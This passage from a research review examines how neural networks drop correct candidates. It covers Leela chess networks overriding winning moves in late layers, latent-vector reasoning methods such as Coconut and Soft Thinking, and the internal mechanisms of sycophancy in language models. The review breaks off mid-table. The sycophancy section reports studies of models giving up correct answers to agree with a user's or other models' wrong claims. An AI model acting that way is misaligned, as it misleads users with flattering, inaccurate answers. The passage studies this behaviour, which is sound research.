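preference = Σ pₗ(m) × [c(after move m) − c(now)]

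Suppose one move improves the player's score for threats by 40 points and another lowers it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 22, and a layer that reverses the probabilities has a preference of −2. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent. The late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

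The researchers then steered against this shift. The best edit, at layer 13, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the edit. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

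The edit also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones. A push towards aggression therefore helps in puzzles even when no layer ranked the right move first. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that the earlier lead matters, although their right moves may just have been closer to first place before the edit.

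Steering at a much earlier layer gives stronger evidence that the final layer is responsible for dropping the right move. An edit at layer 2 that made the network give more weight to an exposed enemy king also recovered many forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the right move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain came in the final layer. The edit therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the final layer's override of that move.

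"Safety" is only a rough label, since the Stockfish scores may not match anything the network represents. Part of the effect comes from the kinds of move involved, because features that better distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves tend to steer the network better. But the three features about threats and the enemy king worked better than this alone would explain.

Training would not have rewarded the override either. Leela's network learns to imitate the search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. They suggest that the network's preference for safety, which works in ordinary games, carries over to rare positions where it fails.

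They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which draws on the finding to train a larger Leela network, also notes that the evidence comes from a different, smaller one.

### Two lines of play at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. Cruz first extended their experiments and found that Leela uses some information about the fifth move and a little about the seventh. Cruz then searched 4 million puzzles and selected 609 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and confidently predicted how each line would continue.

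Replacing the network's state at the square where one line's third move would land often made the other line's first move more likely. Some of this effect is arithmetic, because anything that lowers one line's score raises the other's share of the probability. But the edit is still informative because it disrupts a later move in one line and shifts the choice of first move to the other. L12H12 also appeared to carry information back separately within each line.

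This is some of the clearest evidence that a network holds two candidates with separate support, but the sample is small and heavily filtered, with only 36 to 111 puzzles in each group shown. In a few positions that Cruz constructed with two possible checkmates, the head also linked squares from different lines, so the separation may not be general. The sampled puzzles were chosen because the two moves were nearly tied at the output, so they can't show when the network would drop one of them.

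*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports "parallel reasoning behavior" in Leela and says it fits the design of the policy head. That design makes parallel work easy because the network can build up scores for moves between different squares in different places.

### Parallel candidates or successive guesses

A move that leads at layer 10 and loses at the output could be one of several candidates that the network held together, or one in a series of guesses, each replacing the last. To help distinguish these, the table follows the move that eventually wins in three forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues describe in detail.

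| Puzzle | Move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | Right: queen takes f1 | 59% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| | Played: queen to c8 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2% | 37% |
| Rook sacrifice | Right: rook takes g7 | 83% | 81% | 51% | 32% |
| | Played: king to f1 | 0.3% | 6% | 30% | 53% |
| Queen sacrifice | Right: queen takes b1 | 33% | 42% | 57% | 36.0% |
| | Played: pawn to b5 | 25% | 34% | 9% | 36.1% |

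The queen sacrifice looks like two candidates competing in parallel, because both moves have substantial support from layer 10 to the output. The mate in two looks more like a series of guesses. The network seems to have held several candidates at layer 10, where the main rivals to the right move were two other queen captures, but the move that Leela finally played had almost no probability there. The rook sacrifice falls between these two cases.

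The lens may have missed support for the retreat to c8 that was already present at layer 10 in a form the output step can't read. A better test would be to damage the states that support the retreat at that layer and check whether the right move then wins. It would also help to know how often, across all 8,648 positions, the final move was already a strong second when the right move led.

The override ranks another move above the right one, but the right move usually keeps some probability at the output, 16.9 per cent on average. Some of that probability comes from look-ahead. In the mate in two, cutting the link in L12H12 reduced the right move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The remaining probability matters when Leela plays with its search, which tends to try likelier moves first. When limited to 8 positions, the engine finds the right move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles,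 and with 2,048 it finds it in 99.1 per cent.

A network that plays Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, offers a more direct example of two plans competing. In an experiment in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for one box into the network's internal state. When both routes were two squares from completion, the network extended both to the target, then kept the one with the stronger activity and deleted the other, even though the deleted route was shorter overall. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the shorter route won. Each plan's outcome therefore depended on the other's progress. Because the researchers supplied both plans, the experiment doesn't show how often the network creates such conflicts on its own.

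Forgotten puzzles provide no comparable evidence that one move suppresses another. The final MLP may rank a sacrifice lower because a safer move has gained support, or it may rank sacrifices lower whatever the alternatives are. The candidates would be competing only in the first case, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how the network implements the override.

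## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

Without its search, Leela has a single forward pass to evaluate its moves. A language model that works through a problem in writing gets many passes, but it has to choose a word at the end of each. If a maze has two promising turns, the model writes down one, and the next pass starts from that word. Later positions can still read the earlier middle-layer states through attention, so information about the other turn may remain available, but the new input doesn't include that turn.

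Some newer methods feed a vector from one pass into the next instead of choosing a word. The vector could hold several candidate answers for as long as the reasoning lasts, so if parallel candidates are useful anywhere, they should be useful here. There is a proof that this can work, and small networks trained to do it seem to do something like it. The evidence is much weaker for models that first learned from ordinary text.

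### Feeding a vector back into the model

Researchers call written reasoning a chain of thought. At each step, the next input is the embedding e(w) of the chosen word w, which is the vector that represents the word when it enters the network:

xₜ₊₁ = e(wₜ)

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced, uses the network's own final state instead, after the last rescaling:

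xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

The model repeats this for a set number of latent steps and then returns to words. Training starts from worked solutions in words. At each stage, latent steps replace one more written step, until only the question and answer are left in words. Training scores only the words that come after the latent steps, so it doesn't directly prescribe what the vectors should contain.

CODI uses a similar loop but is trained differently. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a student model that reasons in vectors learns to give the right answer and to match, at certain steps, the internal states of a teacher model that reasons in words.

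Soft Thinking needs no training. It takes the probabilities p that the model gives to the next word and mixes the words' embeddings in those proportions:

xₜ₊₁ = Σₖ pₖ e(k)

If the model assigns "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 × e(left) + 0.4 × e(right), where e(x) is the embedding of x. This input is a mixture by construction, but it is unclear whether the network preserves the mixture. With Coconut, it is also unclear whether the vector contains a mixture in the first place.

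### Searching a graph with one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents the theoretical case. It uses a task in which a list of one-way arrows connects places, and the goal is to find which of two places a starting point leads to. For example, arrows might run from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and a separate arrow from F to G. The question is whether A leads to E or to G.

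A written chain has to pick B or C first. If it picks B, it ends up at D, a dead end, and has to go back. Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can avoid this by keeping every place it has reached in one vector:

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v

Here V_c is the set of places within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of places in that set, and the sum is over their vectors u.

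| Latent step | Places in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |

To take a step, the network uses its first layer to copy each arrow's start and end onto a marker token that follows the arrow in the prompt. In the second layer, the current vector attends to the markers of arrows that start at places it already contains, and adds the places where those arrows end. The MLP then removes small traces of other places and evens out the weights. At the end, the network compares the vector with the two possible answers. E has a weight of 0.45 and G has none, so the network answers E.

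The number of latent steps needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between any two places. For a graph of n places, the best known method for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps. This doesn't prove that reasoning in words is slower, because a better written method might exist. Zhu and colleagues leave that question open.

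The proof also avoids the ambiguity between two cities and one concept by giving every place its own direction at right angles to all the others. This requires more dimensions than the vocabulary has words, and real language models have far fewer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of the vector's parts could share space if their directions were nearly at right angles to each other.

The places in the vector are not competing answers, either. Reaching D isn't evidence against E, and G, which does compete with E, never enters the vector. The places compete only during training, when the network has to predict the next place on the correct route.

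Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network in this way on puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them. Networks that reasoned in words solved about 75 per cent with two layers and 83 per cent with 12, while guessing would solve 50 per cent. At the first latent step, arrows from places already reached received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other arrows. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but arrows on the correct route received 2.23. The trained network therefore seems to search broadly at first and then strongly favour one route, whereas the set in the proof is evenly weighted.

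### Why training can produce a mixture

It is not obvious why a network would learn to do this, because each training example shows only one correct route. A follow-up by the same group, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyses the training of a simplified version. After one step, the score of place v is

β_v = λ_v + μ Σ λ_u

where λ_v is the weight v already had (zero if it is new), the sum covers every arrow into v from a place u already in the vector, and μ is how strongly the network attends to such arrows. If μ is zero, the search never spreads.

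If μ is very large, the network commits too early. Suppose two arrows lead to D and one leads to E, and each arrow adds m to a place's score. With m = 1, D is only 2.7 times as likely as E, but with m = 10 it is about 22,000 times as likely. The correct route sometimes goes through E, and a network that had nearly ruled E out would then incur a large penalty. Training therefore changes μ in proportion to

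d − F(μ)

where d is the number of such arrows into the correct next place and F(μ) is the number the network expects, given its current probabilities. Growth stops when the two are equal, which leaves several places with comparable weights. The exception is when the correct place has the most incoming arrows, in which case μ keeps growing. In a trained two-layer network, the attention gap that corresponds to μ levelled off after about 125 passes through the training data, as the analysis predicts.

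On this account, the mixture represents several candidate answers while the model is uncertain. An ordinary language model also splits its probability between candidates such as Paris and Lyon, but it then has to choose one word, whereas Coconut passes the mixture on to its next step. This suggests that the mixture should not appear when a network can already work out the answer while processing the question, because there is no uncertainty left to represent.

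### Soft Thinking follows the most probable word

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested Soft Thinking on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Across eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, Soft Thinking scored on average about 2 to 6 points lower than written reasoning with randomly drawn words.

To find out why, they examined nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B, one of the models. They compared the model's prediction after the whole mixture with its predictions after only the most probable word and after only the second most probable. The prediction after the mixture was almost the same as the one after the top word, and often completely different from the one after the second word.

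That would be unsurprising if the top word made up nearly all of the mixture, so Wu and colleagues picked steps where the two words led to different continuations and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In the logit lens, signs of both continuations grew over the first two or three layers. After that, the second word's continuation faded and the readings came to match those for the first word alone. Gurnee and colleagues, using a different lens, also found that blended countries resolved into one country inside the network. The logit lens is a poor guide, though, to exactly which early layer this happens in.

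Adding random noise to the weights before mixing raised average scores to 0.4 to 1.1 points above those of written reasoning. The noise changes which word has the largest weight, so one would expect this gain from a model that follows one path at a time but sometimes takes a different one.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, compared QwQ-32B's internal states after a mixture of words with its states after the mixture's top word alone. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about as much as a mixture of 96 per cent one word and 4 per cent another, while an even split between two words has 0.69. With inputs this close to a single word, the states would be nearly identical whether or not the network can preserve a mixture. The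 result shows that Soft Thinking rarely gives the model more than one word with substantial weight, and the 0.6/0.4 test is better evidence about what happens when it does.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also mixed random words in equal proportions in Pythia-1B. The entropy of the layer readings dropped sharply in the last layers, but stayed near its maximum in an untrained copy with random weights. They take this to mean that training on next-word prediction makes a model commit to one word. However, a trained model also ends with a confident prediction after ordinary text, and an untrained one gives nearly equal probability to every word after any input. The drop could therefore occur even if the prediction drew on all the words in the mixture.

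Preserving the mixture would not always help, either. Many of the mixtures combined items such as two kinds of bracket, so they reflected uncertainty about formatting rather than about how to solve the problem.

### Removing the latent steps

Coconut trains the model to use its vectors, so it should have a better chance. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other pretrained models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA. ProsQA puzzles put the arrow task into words, with facts such as "every dax is a wug" and a question about which of two groups Rex belongs to. They then removed all the latent steps. GPT-2 still solved 99.0 per cent of the puzzles, and no model lost more than 1 percentage point.

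The final answer also ranked first in the readings from the first latent step onwards, and the readings showed no sign of the places in between. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the models find the answer while processing the question and then copy it from one latent step to the next. This fits the idea that a network carries several candidates only when it is uncertain. It doesn't show whether the models compute several routes in parallel within the forward passes that process the question, as they may do in two-step recall.

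Coconut's developers had reported that its successive latent steps look like a search. The steps show places further and further from the start, first several at once and then mainly the right one. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern depends on the feedback loop in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a control from GPT-2 with the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the fed-back state with learned vectors that were the same for every question. In another variant, they kept the feedback but mixed examples from other stages into the training.

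The control showed the same search-like pattern without feedback, and the pattern reversed in the variant with mixed stages, which kept the feedback. The pattern therefore appears to come from the order of training. The model is trained to produce the next written step after a given number of latent steps, and any model that learns this must be able to identify places at that distance. The probability was also concentrated on places that lead to the answer. If the model carried candidates in parallel, wrong options would keep some of the probability.

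The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, with its latent steps and after their removal.

| Model | Graph, with | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

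Coconut relies heavily on its latent steps for arithmetic but doesn't need them for the graph puzzles, which seem well suited to parallel search. Aswal and colleagues confirmed this by patching the states of all the latent steps from one question into a run on another. For arithmetic, this restored much of the original output in both Coconut and CODI, but for the graph puzzles it restored almost none.

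Part of the fall to 7.7 per cent may come from the unfamiliar input. The variant with mixed stages improved to 39.1 per cent without its latent steps, close to the 41.9 per cent of a model that reasons in words. It probably went back to writing out its reasoning, because it was trained on all the stages throughout.

Even on arithmetic, a single latent step rarely showed more than one intermediate result. The vectors seem to contribute to the calculation there without holding many candidates. This measure is not decisive, though, because it appears to be based on results from the reference solution and could miss a rival calculation.

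### The evidence from Latent-SFT

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a method called Latent-SFT. Like Soft Thinking, the method uses mixtures of word embeddings, but it trains the model to produce them. An encoder first compresses each short stretch of a written solution, for example two tokens, into one mixture. The model must be able to continue the solution from that mixture. It then learns to generate such mixtures itself, with random noise added to the targets.

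With this method, a Llama model with a billion parameters solved an average of 55.8 per cent of problems across four arithmetic sets, compared with 53.8 per cent after training on written solutions, and it used about 10 steps instead of 57. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8 to 79.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. A method can compress reasoning this well without following several solutions at once, so Deng and colleagues tested for that separately.

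They had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to grade-school problems. For each solution, they took the probability that every latent step gave to the matching tokens, averaged its logarithm over the steps, and converted the results into shares P that add up to 1. The effective number of paths is then

N = exp(−Σ P ln P)

N is 1 when one solution has all the support and 4 when four solutions have equal support. N averaged about 3 to 4, and most problems had an N above 1.7, the threshold chosen for parallel reasoning.

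This measure can easily suggest parallel paths when the model clearly favours one solution. Suppose there are four solutions and six latent steps, and at every step the first solution gets twice the probability of each of the others. Averaging over the steps gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so N = 3.8. But the probability of a whole solution is the product of its probabilities at each step, so the first solution is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as each of the others, and N calculated from those shares would be 1.3. N would also be 4 if all four solutions had equally little support. Alternative solutions to a problem also often share numbers, so support for one can count as support for another.

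The mixtures also contain several words by design, because each one compresses successive tokens of a single solution. Deng and colleagues confirm that most latent steps cover more than one token of the reference solution. A mixture can therefore contain both a 9 and an 18 because the solution needs them in sequence. The evidence so far comes only from reading the mixtures. To show that they hold separate candidate solutions, researchers would have to weaken one solution in the mixtures and check whether the model continues with another.

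In *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that support for superposition in latent reasoning comes largely from synthetic tasks. They trained CODI on several correct solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of 512 attempts was right. The share solved rose from 28.4 to 37.0 per cent on advanced mathematics but stayed at about 52 per cent on arithmetic. Single-attempt accuracy fell slightly on both. Training on several solutions can therefore make a model's answers more varied, but that doesn't require one vector to hold all of them.

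Their own method draws a fresh set of latent vectors for each attempt instead of using one mixed state. It solved 39.8 per cent of the advanced problems with fresh sets and 38.5 per cent when it reused one set for all 512 attempts. Most of the variety among attempts evidently came from the random choice of words in the answer.

### Networks trained from scratch

The best evidence for usable mixtures comes from small networks that were never trained on ordinary text. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained such networks on a version of ProsQA with only 40 symbols. A two-layer network solved 94.5 per cent of the puzzles with its latent steps and 13.8 per cent without them. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so removing the steps probably also stopped the network from giving valid answers, and the drop therefore exaggerates how much of the search took place in the latent steps. The contrast with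 the fine-tuned models is still large.

In the readings, the correct next place had the highest probability at each intermediate step, but wrong neighbours still had a substantial share. These are averages over many puzzles, so the same pattern could arise if the network followed a single branch each time and sometimes chose the wrong one. But such a network would often reach a dead end, which is hard to reconcile with 94.5 per cent accuracy.

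The width of the vector matters more than the number of layers. In the next table, all four networks have about 15 million parameters, and the percentages are averages over three training runs.

| Layers | Width of the vector | With latent steps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The narrow, deep networks gain little from their latent steps. This broadly agrees with the proof, which requires a separate direction for every place. But the proof would require only somewhat more than 120 dimensions for 40 symbols, so networks in practice seem to need far more dimensions than the minimum.

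It is less clear whether learning from ordinary text prevents mixtures in the fine-tuned models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a 12-layer network as wide as GPT-2 still needed its latent steps when trained from scratch. Practice with written steps doesn't explain it either, because networks that first learned to solve the puzzles in words also developed mixtures. But the networks trained from scratch got simpler puzzles and a different training recipe, which never showed them a complete written solution. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with that same recipe would help separate the two explanations.

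For now, usable mixtures seem to require a wide vector, training that uses latent steps from the start, and a task in which the network can't yet identify the right step. Even under these conditions, removing every latent step shows only that the network depends on its vectors, not that it uses each candidate separately. A more precise experiment would subtract C from the first vector in the graph example and leave B in place. If the network searches in parallel, E should disappear from the second vector while D remains.

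## Correct answers that give way to a user's opinion

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user favours a wrong one. A model that answers a chemistry question with "helium" may switch to "hydrogen" if the user says they think the answer is hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophancy, and many attribute it to training that rewards answers people approve of.

Two processes could produce the switch. The network may first settle on "helium" and then drop it in a later layer, much as the chess network dropped some winning sacrifices. If so, "helium" should rank highest in the middle layers. Or the opinion may steer the network towards "hydrogen" from the start, so that "helium" never becomes a candidate. The middle layers may then show only "hydrogen", even though the model answers correctly without the opinion.

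### A late shift towards the user's answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tracked models' switch to the user's answer layer by layer. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with the user on 63.7 per cent of questions on average. The user's claimed expertise changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

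At each layer, they read the logits of the four letters with the logit lens and put them on a scale from 0 to 1:

score(x) = (lₓ − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here lₓ is the logit of letter x, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct letter nor the user's letter had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct letter pulled ahead in runs without the user's opinion, while the user's letter did so in runs with it.

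Wang and colleagues' curves fit poorly with their description of this as an override of learned knowledge. They note that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when the opinion is present, so later layers had little to override. The score also doesn't show how strong a preference is, since logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same four scores as logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11.

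They then used activation patching. Copying a state from a run without the user's opinion into one that included it cut Llama's agreement rate by 36 per cent, and the reverse edit raised agreement to 47 per cent. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last, and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27 of 28. The state there is almost the finished answer, so replacing it should change the output whether the model had discarded the correct answer or never formed it.

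Models also sometimes agree with a user on questions they had not answered correctly in the first place. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adopted the user's suggestion on 50.5 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 72.6 per cent of those it had got wrong. A search for discarded correct answers therefore has to start from questions the model can answer.

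### Heads that respond to false claims

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models register the user's mistake and agree regardless. The evidence is an overlap between the attention heads involved in three tasks: responding to a user who states an answer and asks "Am I correct?", judging whether a statement is true, and lying when the prompt instructs the model to.

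For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between two versions of the prompt. The versions differed in whether the user was wrong or right, whether a statement was false or true, or whether the model was told to lie or to be honest. Pandey then compared the top √N heads from each task, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two random selections of that size would share about one head, since √N × √N / N = 1.

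| Model | Top heads compared | Shared by sycophancy and true/false judgement | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

In twelve models, 40 to 87 per cent of the top attention heads for sycophancy were also top heads for true/false judgement. In seven models, 25 to 74 per cent were also top heads for instructed lying. (Pandey calls the true/false task "factual lying", although the model only judges whether a statement is true.) Pandey also patched individual connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, and the sizes of the connections' effects were almost perfectly correlated across the three tasks.

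Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on true/false statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads evidently help Gemma resist false claims. The signal can also persist when behaviour changes. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training, yet the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51.

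None of this shows that the signal is present when the model agrees with a mistake. Pandey averaged the heads' outputs over all the wrong claims, and Gemma rejected most of them. A signal that appeared only when Gemma rejected a claim would produce the same ranking, and silencing it would still make the model more sycophantic.

Pandey used the logit lens to measure the gap between runs in which the model disagreed with the user and runs in which it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and shrank to 8.9 by the output. Pandey reads this as a correct judgement that later layers override. But if the model had first leaned towards disagreeing in both groups, the gap should have been small in the middle layers and grown later. The large gap there suggests that the groups had already separated.

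The results also vary between models. Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its rate of agreement by 61 percentage points. When Pandey ranked heads by patching instead of by the size of their output, sycophancy and true/false judgement shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even a reliable signal that a claim is wrong would not be a candidate answer, because a model can reject Sydney as the capital of Australia without representing Canberra.

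### An opinion that arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion and wrongly when it did. They copied the state at the last position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. If this restores the correct letter, the copied state may have removed the opinion's influence, or it may have brought in an answer that was already computed.

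To tell these apart, they added a control in which nobody states an opinion but two labels are swapped. Suppose option D is helium, the correct answer, and option B is hydrogen. In the control, the texts stay in place, but helium is now labeled B and hydrogen D. The model's answer changes from D to B, as it does when a user favors B, but here B is correct. Since there is no opinion to remove, a patch from the original run can restore D only if it carries a finished answer.

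They measured the effect of each patch as

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_original − Δ_target)

where Δ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one, and "target" is the run that receives the patch. If Δ is 4 in the original run, −2 under the opinion and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery in the label-swap control stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. With the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The last position therefore seems to carry the opinion for several layers before it carries an answer letter. In the logit lens, all four letters stayed close to 25 per cent up to layer 16. The user's letter then rose without the correct letter leading first. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion biases the retrieval of the answer. They found the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

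The control can't detect a choice stored as a position in the list. The work on multiple-choice questions showed that a network can represent its choice as "the fourth option" before it finds the matching letter. Helium is the fourth option in both the original and the swapped run, so copying such a choice between them would change nothing. The network may therefore make its choice somewhat earlier and find the letter at layer 17.

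Chen and colleagues also identified two groups of attention heads. Opinion heads, found before layer 17, affected the answer in the run with the opinion but had little effect in the label-swap control. Retrieval heads, found from layer 17 onwards, mattered in both. Probes trained on each group's output gave different results:

| Heads | Run without the opinion | Run with the opinion |
|---|---|---|
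| Opinion heads | neither answer strongly readable | user's answer readable |
| Retrieval heads | correct answer readable | user's answer readable |

The retrieval heads therefore seem to carry whichever answer the model is about to give. If the correct answer were a strong runner-up at the last position, their output would probably contain it even when the prompt includes the user's opinion.

The opinion heads carry something closer to a pointer than to an answer. When the researchers copied a retrieval head's output into an unrelated question, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. But the pointer doesn't depend on shared wording. Eight of the ten most important opinion heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming its letter.

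Replacing the output of just four opinion heads with their output from the run without the opinion reduced sycophancy on these questions from 100 to 13.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that the heads cause the wrong answers, but it isn't evidence that the model carried the correct answer alongside the wrong one, because later layers can retrieve the correct answer in the usual way once the opinion's influence is removed.

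When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of the heads specific to this challenge, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Here the correct answer does seem to be present before the model gives a different one. But the model had already written the correct answer in its first reply, so its presence is unsurprising, and being able to read an answer from a head doesn't prove that the head suppresses it.

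### A probe that is wrong almost every time

Responses from other AI models can put the same pressure on a model as a user's opinion. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) took 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B normally answered correctly with a probability above 80 per cent, and added responses from three other models that all argued for the same wrong option. They had trained a probe on ordinary runs to read the correct letter from the state at the last position, and they applied it unchanged to the runs under pressure.

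| Source of the wrong answer | Questions moved to the wrong answer | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| User insists on it | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three models, quoted by the user | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| Three models, presented as Llama's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| Three models with weak arguments, presented as a tool's output | 99.75% | 0.5% |

In the middle column, a question counts as moved if the state at layer 25 was closer to the typical state for the wrong letter than to the typical state for the correct letter.

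If pressure had erased all information about the answer, the probe would still have been right on about 100 of the 400 questions by chance, because each question had four options. In the last row it was right on only 2. For it to miss the correct letter so consistently, the information it received under pressure must have pointed to another letter.

The 35.5 per cent in the first row is harder to interpret, because the signal could have weakened on every question, or the readout could have stayed correct on some questions and flipped completely on others.

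Even after a complete flip, the network could still contain the correct answer at another position or in a form that this probe does not detect. The probe was trained on ordinary runs, where the correct letter was nearly always the letter the model was about to output, so the training data could not teach it to distinguish the two. At the last layer, the probe probably reads the coming output, so its failure there mainly confirms that the model is about to answer wrongly.

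Two further edits provide better evidence about whether the correct letter was a runner-up. On 50 questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo took the 100 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 19 that pressure had changed most and reset them to their normal values. The wrong letter's probability fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the correct letter's rose by only 3.5. They also subtracted the average effect of pressure from the state at layer 25. The wrong letter lost 32.5 points and the correct one gained 10.5. Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong letters. If the correct letter had been a strong runner-up at these layers, it should have gained the most.

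Nearly all the effect of the first edit came from restoring features that pressure had weakened. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than activating a special mechanism for agreeing. Models without training on human feedback (the "RLHF" of the title) gave way at least as often as those with it in 10 of 12 comparisons. Chen and colleagues similarly found most of Llama's opinion heads in its base model, though later training more than doubled their effect. Training on human feedback therefore can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

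### A correct option that the output position ignores

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) tested a related failure in which the user doesn't propose a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they put a statement of harmful intent before each question. That is about the level of guessing, so Claude was not reliably choosing the wrong option.

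They considered three explanations. The harmful context might change which option the network represents as correct. The network might promote the correct option and then reverse that choice in a late layer. Or something might prevent the network from promoting the correct option at all.

A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases, though weaker than usual. This counts against the first explanation. The attention heads that normally retrieve the answer often attended more to the wrong option, which counts against a late flip.

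The third explanation fits how attention works. An attention head gives more weight to earlier positions whose key vectors better match the query vector at the current position. Features in the two vectors can raise or lower the match. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer matches a key feature for correct answers, which increases attention to the correct option. When the prompt showed harmful intent, a refusal feature in the query combined with harm-related features in the keys to reduce attention. Suppressing that refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

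This is the best evidence here that a network can represent the correct answer and still not use it. It doesn't show that the network overrides the correct answer late, because the correct option often failed to reach the position where the output forms. A network can therefore hold the correct answer at one position but not at another. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and one of them doesn't fully fit the rest. Making the wrong option seem more harmful restored accuracy to 81 per cent, but making the correct one seem less harmful did not reliably help.

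### Where the studies agree and conflict

The table compares timings for Llama-3.1-8B from three of the studies. They largely agree once one allows for what each method detects.

| What the method detects | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|
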